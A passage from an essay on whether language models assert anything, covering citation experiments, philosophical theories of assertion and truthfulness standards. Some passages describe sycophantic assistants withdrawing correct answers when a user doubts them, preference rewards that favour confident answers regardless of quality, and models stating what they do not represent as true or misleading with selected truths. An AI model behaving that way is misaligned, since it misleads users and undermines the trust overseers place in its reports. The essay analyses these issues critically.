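Models without such training had room to improve. *SelfCite* reports an average citation F1 of 65.6 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet across five sets of tasks with long documents. Claude 3 Sonnet did best on summarising government reports, scoring 84.1, compared with 79.8 for GPT-4o.

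van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the decision to cite. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions with a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and told it to add a citation only if it used the document. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured the effect on d, the model's score for the bracket that opens a citation minus its score for a full stop:

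effect = (d after copying − d with irrelevant document) / (d with relevant document − d with irrelevant document)

For example, d might be 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation from the first run into the second raises d to 1, the effect is 3/6, meaning that the activation restores half of the difference.

The citing behaviour seems to begin when a name in the document matches one in the question. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model then carries information about the match to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activations at that one word between the runs was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour, even though the question's wording was identical in both. Many components in the middle layers then contribute, and later layers add up the results. Disrupting one of the middle components removed more than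 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could produce a citation on its own.

If citing depended on whether the model took the answer from the document, the activations at the answer, "Kampala", should have been among the most important. They weren't, although signals from earlier in the text came together there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide to cite through a shortcut that runs alongside the process of answering.

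Strengthening the relevant components by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Weakening a stricter selection of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. When questions required combining several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the model still almost always failed.

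This is the most direct evidence so far that a citation and the answer before it can have different causes, but it comes from one small model and very simple documents. van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't show that answering and citing are separate. The irrelevant documents were also random facts about other subjects, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones just by checking whether they mentioned Uganda. Matching names may therefore be less of a shortcut than it looks. A better test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model answered "Kampala" and cited that document anyway, the matching name alone would have triggered the citation.

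## When a trained model states something, is it asserting it?

Someone who writes that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and cites a source normally vouches for both the claim and the reference. When a language model produces the same words, it is unclear whether anyone vouches for them. Whether the model has asserted anything depends on what assertion requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

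A speaker can utter a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* uses this example to explain Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the force with which someone puts it forward.

### Belief, knowledge and commitment

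On an account that goes back at least to Kant, asserting something means expressing a belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so later versions require only that speakers represent themselves as believing what they say. The usual evidence is G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it, but nobody can sensibly say it. In the first half, the speaker claims to believe that it is raining, and in the second half, the speaker denies believing it.

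Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a rule instead:

One must: assert p only if one knows p.

Liars break this rule but still make assertions, because being subject to the rule is what makes an utterance an assertion. Williamson supports the rule with a lottery example. Your ticket in a million-ticket draw has a 99.9999% chance of losing, yet it seems wrong for a friend who hasn't heard the result to tell you flatly that it lost. Other philosophers think the rule should require truth, belief or justification instead of knowledge. Suppose a woman says she has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. Her claim is false but seems proper, which favours the justification rule. The most recent surveys of ordinary speakers also favour it.

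Robert Brandom treats asserting as taking on a commitment. The speaker has to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, and hearers may claim whatever follows from it. If a colleague tells you the train leaves at six, you can repeat this and refer anyone who doubts it to her.

### A base model in the forum

Suppose a base model continues the thread of mistaken tourists by writing that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The sentence fits what the poster would believe. The model may write "Sydney" even if it represents Canberra as the capital, as experiments with probes suggest it may. Williamson's rule doesn't apply here, because training rewarded the model for matching what people write, whether or not anyone knew it. The model also isn't committed to defending the claim, because it writes every side of the argument. If the next post asks "How do you know?", the model might continue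 with the poster's defence, or with a third tourist who makes fun of them both.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function, roughly that of saying how things are. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't meet this condition, since its outputs may have no function beyond being probable.

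Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on text by many people learns to infer what the writer of a passage believes and wants, because this helps it predict what comes next. On his account, if the model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the belief belongs to the writer, real or imagined, and the model represents it much as a novelist keeps track of what a character knows. *Simulators*, an essay that appeared online the same year, describes a language model as something that simulates characters without being any of them. On both accounts, it makes little sense to ask what the base model itself thinks about Australia.

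Some philosophers deny that a model's output has literal meaning, let alone that it asserts anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they wouldn't have told anyone anything. One reply is that a model's words inherit their meaning from the people whose usage it learned, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend their argument against such replies. Even if they are right, a reader can learn from an assistant that Australia's capital is Canberra, so readers still need to know when to rely on such output.

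### An assistant that answers

Now suppose that a user asks a fine-tuned assistant for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra".

On the belief account, it is unclear whether a trained model asserts what it states. A speaker can assert something without believing it, but arguably must be able to believe or disbelieve it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) cites an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which shifting the activations of two LLaMA models along a certain direction made them treat false statements as true and true statements as false. A state that tracks truth and affects what the model writes is at least somewhat like a belief. Whether it is close enough depends partly on how demanding a notion of belief the account requires.

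The assistant fits Brandom's account of assertion better than one might expect. Williams and Bayne point out that advanced chatbots defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid blatant contradiction and take back what turns out to be unsupported. Some of this is less impressive than it looks, because a sycophantic assistant also takes back correct answers as soon as a user doubts them, which means it isn't defending them. It is also unclear whether the model or the assistant in a single conversation would be the one committed. If a model answers Canberra in most conversations and Sydney in the others, each conversation may be consistent, but the model as a whole has committed itself to two different capitals of Australia.

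The knowledge account also raises the question of what makes a rule apply to a machine at all. Butlin and Viebahn answer that the people a system talks to must be able to sanction it. They must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their assessments, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on human feedback might make it sensitive to their assessments. They doubt that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since that would require it to have interests, and probably to be conscious or to care about something.

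To show why sensitivity to credibility isn't enough for assertion, they describe a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People can track its record and it responds to their complaints, but it seems odd to say that it asserts the temperature.

### Almost asserting

Williams and Bayne think both sides have a point. Besides the behaviour just described, they give two reasons to count some chatbot output as assertion: informing people is arguably part of the output's function, and chatbots seem to switch between asserting, asking, warning and pretending. Anyone who worries about hallucination already relies on the second reason, because a false sentence in a short story is not a hallucination.

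Four objections to this are that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't track what their listeners think, and aren't bound by the norms of assertion.

Williams and Bayne base their solution on a comparison with young children. When asked what she did today, a toddler might say "zoo!", and her parents understand that she went to the zoo. She only partly understands the word, has a rough sense of what others know and cares little about her reputation. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. They place chatbots in the same region between asserting and not asserting, though with a different mix of abilities. A chatbot can defend a claim much better than a toddler can, but the toddler, unlike the chatbot, has seen a zoo.

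Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel, who doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree. This seems right for promises, since someone either promised or didn't. But the abilities behind assertion clearly develop gradually, and it would be strange if a child's sentences turned from noise into assertions all at once. The thermometer is a harder case for the idea that assertion comes in degrees, because it also meets some of the conditions. Williams and Bayne reply that it can't explain its readings or switch to asking questions, and that if it could, people would be less sure that it wasn't on the way to asserting.

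This account describes the in-between cases well, but it leaves open what a user may expect from a proto-asserter. A parent who hears a child say "zoo!" confirms it with whoever took the child out.

Another option is to change the concept of assertion. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests abstracting away from the human features in existing theories until the concept fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that someone would first have to produce the revised theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. Otherwise, the change only settles how to use the word "assertion".

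*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows for the possibility that machines only "quasi-assert", because real assertion needs intentions. If quasi-assertion passes on knowledge in the same way, the missing intentions may not matter much. An airport announcement, for example, tells passengers about a gate change whether an employee or a computer makes it. The paper still concludes that present-day models can't assert because they aren't cooperative partners in conversation. This is a better objection than pointing to a definition, because listeners actually rely on cooperation. Its force depends on how the model was trained, since a model that leaves out a hedge to please a rater is cooperating less than one that admits it doesn't know.

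### If the assistant is only a character

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing, with the helpful assistant as one of the parts the model plays. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that claims to have thought of one may have chosen nothing. If the user regenerates its final answer, it can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. When it said that the object was smaller than a car, there was no object for it to have a belief about. The example fits older chatbots best, because a current model that reasons in private before it replies could write an object down first.

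According to Mallory's fictionalism, people who talk to a chatbot make believe that it is a speaker, as a child makes believe that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne find this unsatisfying because, on Mallory's view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop.

Role-play explains why the same model can sound like an encyclopedia in one context and a confused tourist in another, as the experiments on personas also suggest, but it's a weaker reason to deny that the assistant asserts anything. A company's spokesman plays a part too, and he still makes assertions. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department doesn't invite the audience to believe it, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a drug dose wants to believe the answer, and the developer has trained the model for such uses.

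### Is the output indifferent to truth?

Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires attention to the truth in order to hide it. Some philosophers argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it happens to be right. If the model has no intentions, they argue, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has any, they are to produce text that passes for human, as it was built to do. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. They also consider a stronger charge, that the model misleads people about what it is doing by presenting itself as a normal conversation partner, but this depends on more controversial assumptions about its having intentions.

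*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a similar criticism of preference training. A model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar implies that it is in a position to know. The paper attributes this to the reward, which it says encodes "politeness to persons, indifference to truth-conditions". This fits the reward models that gave higher scores to responses with a high confidence score, regardless of the answer's quality.

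Calling a model "indifferent" to truth can mean several things. If it means only that the model has no desire for truth, the charge follows from the model having no desires. But the charge is then equally true of a railway timetable, and nobody could infer from it how often the timetable is wrong.

A more useful meaning is that the output would have been the same if the facts had been different. Whether that is true depends on the question. If Australia had made Melbourne its permanent capital, encyclopedias would say so, and even a base model completing an encyclopedia article would write "Melbourne". Its output there depends on the truth through what people write. In the forum the dependence is much weaker, because the output follows the posters' mistake. When a model makes up a birthday for Ines Halvorsen, the date would have been the same whatever her real birthday was. The bullshit argument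 is right about the invented birthday, the sort of case that made it persuasive, but it doesn't extend to the answer about the capital.

Training that penalizes errors makes a model's statements depend more on whether they are true, because a wrong answer then loses points even if it would have convinced a rater. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, models also abstained more often when the penalty for mistakes was higher. A system indifferent to whether its answers were correct would have no reason to do this.

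A defender of the argument could reply that such a model is sensitive to reward, like a student who checks facts only for the grade. That may be correct about motives, but the student's essay is still more reliable than one written for a teacher who marks style, and readers are right to treat the two differently. A better objection is that the reward depends on an answer key. The model learns any errors in the key, and most questions people ask have no key, so its tendency to be accurate has to carry over from the questions that developers can check. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

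Butlin and Viebahn's argument can accommodate this change. They grant that the outputs of models fine-tuned for correctness may have a descriptive function, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth, but they deny that this makes the models asserters. The example of a thermometer supports them, since its reading depends on the temperature more closely than most people's remarks about the weather do, yet it asserts nothing. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, such as tree rings. Sensitivity to truth makes something a good source, but an informant must also be accountable for what it says. Training penalties may not make a model accountable, because they change its weights without obviously being bad for it.

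### Models and Moore's paradox

Asserting something also seems to involve some grasp of what assertion demands of a speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's paradox to test eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 for this grasp. They turned 200 statements into sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that", attributed them to an imaginary speaker, and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

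Paraphrasing the sentences didn't raise acceptance, so the models hadn't simply memorised the wording. Their judgements also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add a comment, and she says she doesn't believe it. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it, so her comment should no longer sound odd. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary coherent sentences.

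Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers, though the results so far look like understanding. They then asked each model, in separate prompts, what it could say in a given state of mind and what state of mind could lead a speaker to say given words. In one situation, the evidence shows that p is true but the speaker still believes it isn't. The models would only deny p as speakers, but as listeners they judged that someone in that situation could say "p, but I don't believe that". The two answers should have matched if the models had interpreted Robin by asking what they would say in her place. Reasoning made the mismatches more frequent, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning.

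The models' answers also seemed to allow a speaker to assert whatever she believes, even against her evidence. If the surveys that favour justification are right, people apply a stricter rule. But a model could be wrong about what Robin may say and still be careful about its own claims, just as many people follow the norms of assertion without ever having thought about them.

### Asserting through a machine

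Perhaps the developer of a chatbot, or the company that deploys it, makes assertions through it. Nickel compares artificial speech to the words of an eight-year-old girl whose father has sent her to buy flour. The father is making the request, even though his daughter speaks for him. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that stands behind the traffic fines its AI system issues.

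This account works for the police, who have adopted everything the system issues as their own. It works less well for a general chatbot. No one at the company has considered the sentence about Ines Halvorsen's birthday, and the company may never have agreed to stand behind whatever the model writes. Williams and Bayne, following Butlin and Viebahn, add a dilemma. If the chatbot only relays someone's words, as an actor reads a script, the account ignores how much of the wording and content is the chatbot's own. If the chatbot is free to interpret what the party it speaks for thinks, as an ambassador does for her government, then it is itself asserting something about that party, and the objections about understanding and norms all apply again.

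*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility. A person who relies on a false statement has a complaint against whoever made it, but in this case no one counts as having made it. Either the machines don't speak at all, and people are badly mistaken about what they are reading, or the notion of responsibility has to become broad enough to include them. The gap may be smaller in law than in conversation, since a legislature can make a company liable for harm without deciding who said what. The user would then be compensated, though there would still be no one who had told her the falsehood.

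### A standard that doesn't wait for the answer

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues proposed judging AI systems by whether their statements are true. Rules against lying usually depend on what the speaker believed, which is hard to establish for a person and much harder for a model. Evaluators can check a statement against the evidence without examining the inner workings of the system that made it.

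Since no system can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. An invented birthday for Ines Halvorsen qualifies, because it is almost certainly wrong and models can partly tell which questions they are likely to fail. An answer that agreed with every reference book would not qualify if someone later discovered that all the books were wrong. Evans and colleagues imagine some institutions that test systems before release and others that rule on disputed statements afterwards.

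Much of this resembles the justification norm for assertion, except that it is imposed on the system from outside. Nobody has to show that the model understands the norm, accepts it or minds being caught breaking it. Developers can also measure compliance, and they can hold a machine to a stricter standard than people hold one another. For example, they can treat it as a fault when an assistant repeats a superstition to millions of users, even though people would excuse a neighbour who repeated it in good faith.

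The standard doesn't cover insincerity. A model that represents one thing as true and states another would pass whenever the statement happened to be correct, although a developer would want to know about the mismatch. A ban on false statements also doesn't stop a model from misleading people with a selection of true ones. Finally, the standard needs institutions to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues recognise the danger that a government could use them for censorship.

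The standard still needs some of the theory of speech acts, because an evaluator has to know which outputs are statements before applying it. This is easy to tell when a user asks for a short story or a drug dose. But suppose a user pastes the tourists' thread into an assistant and asks it to finish the last post. "Sydney" is a good continuation but a false answer, and whether it counts as a continuation or an answer depends on what the user wanted.
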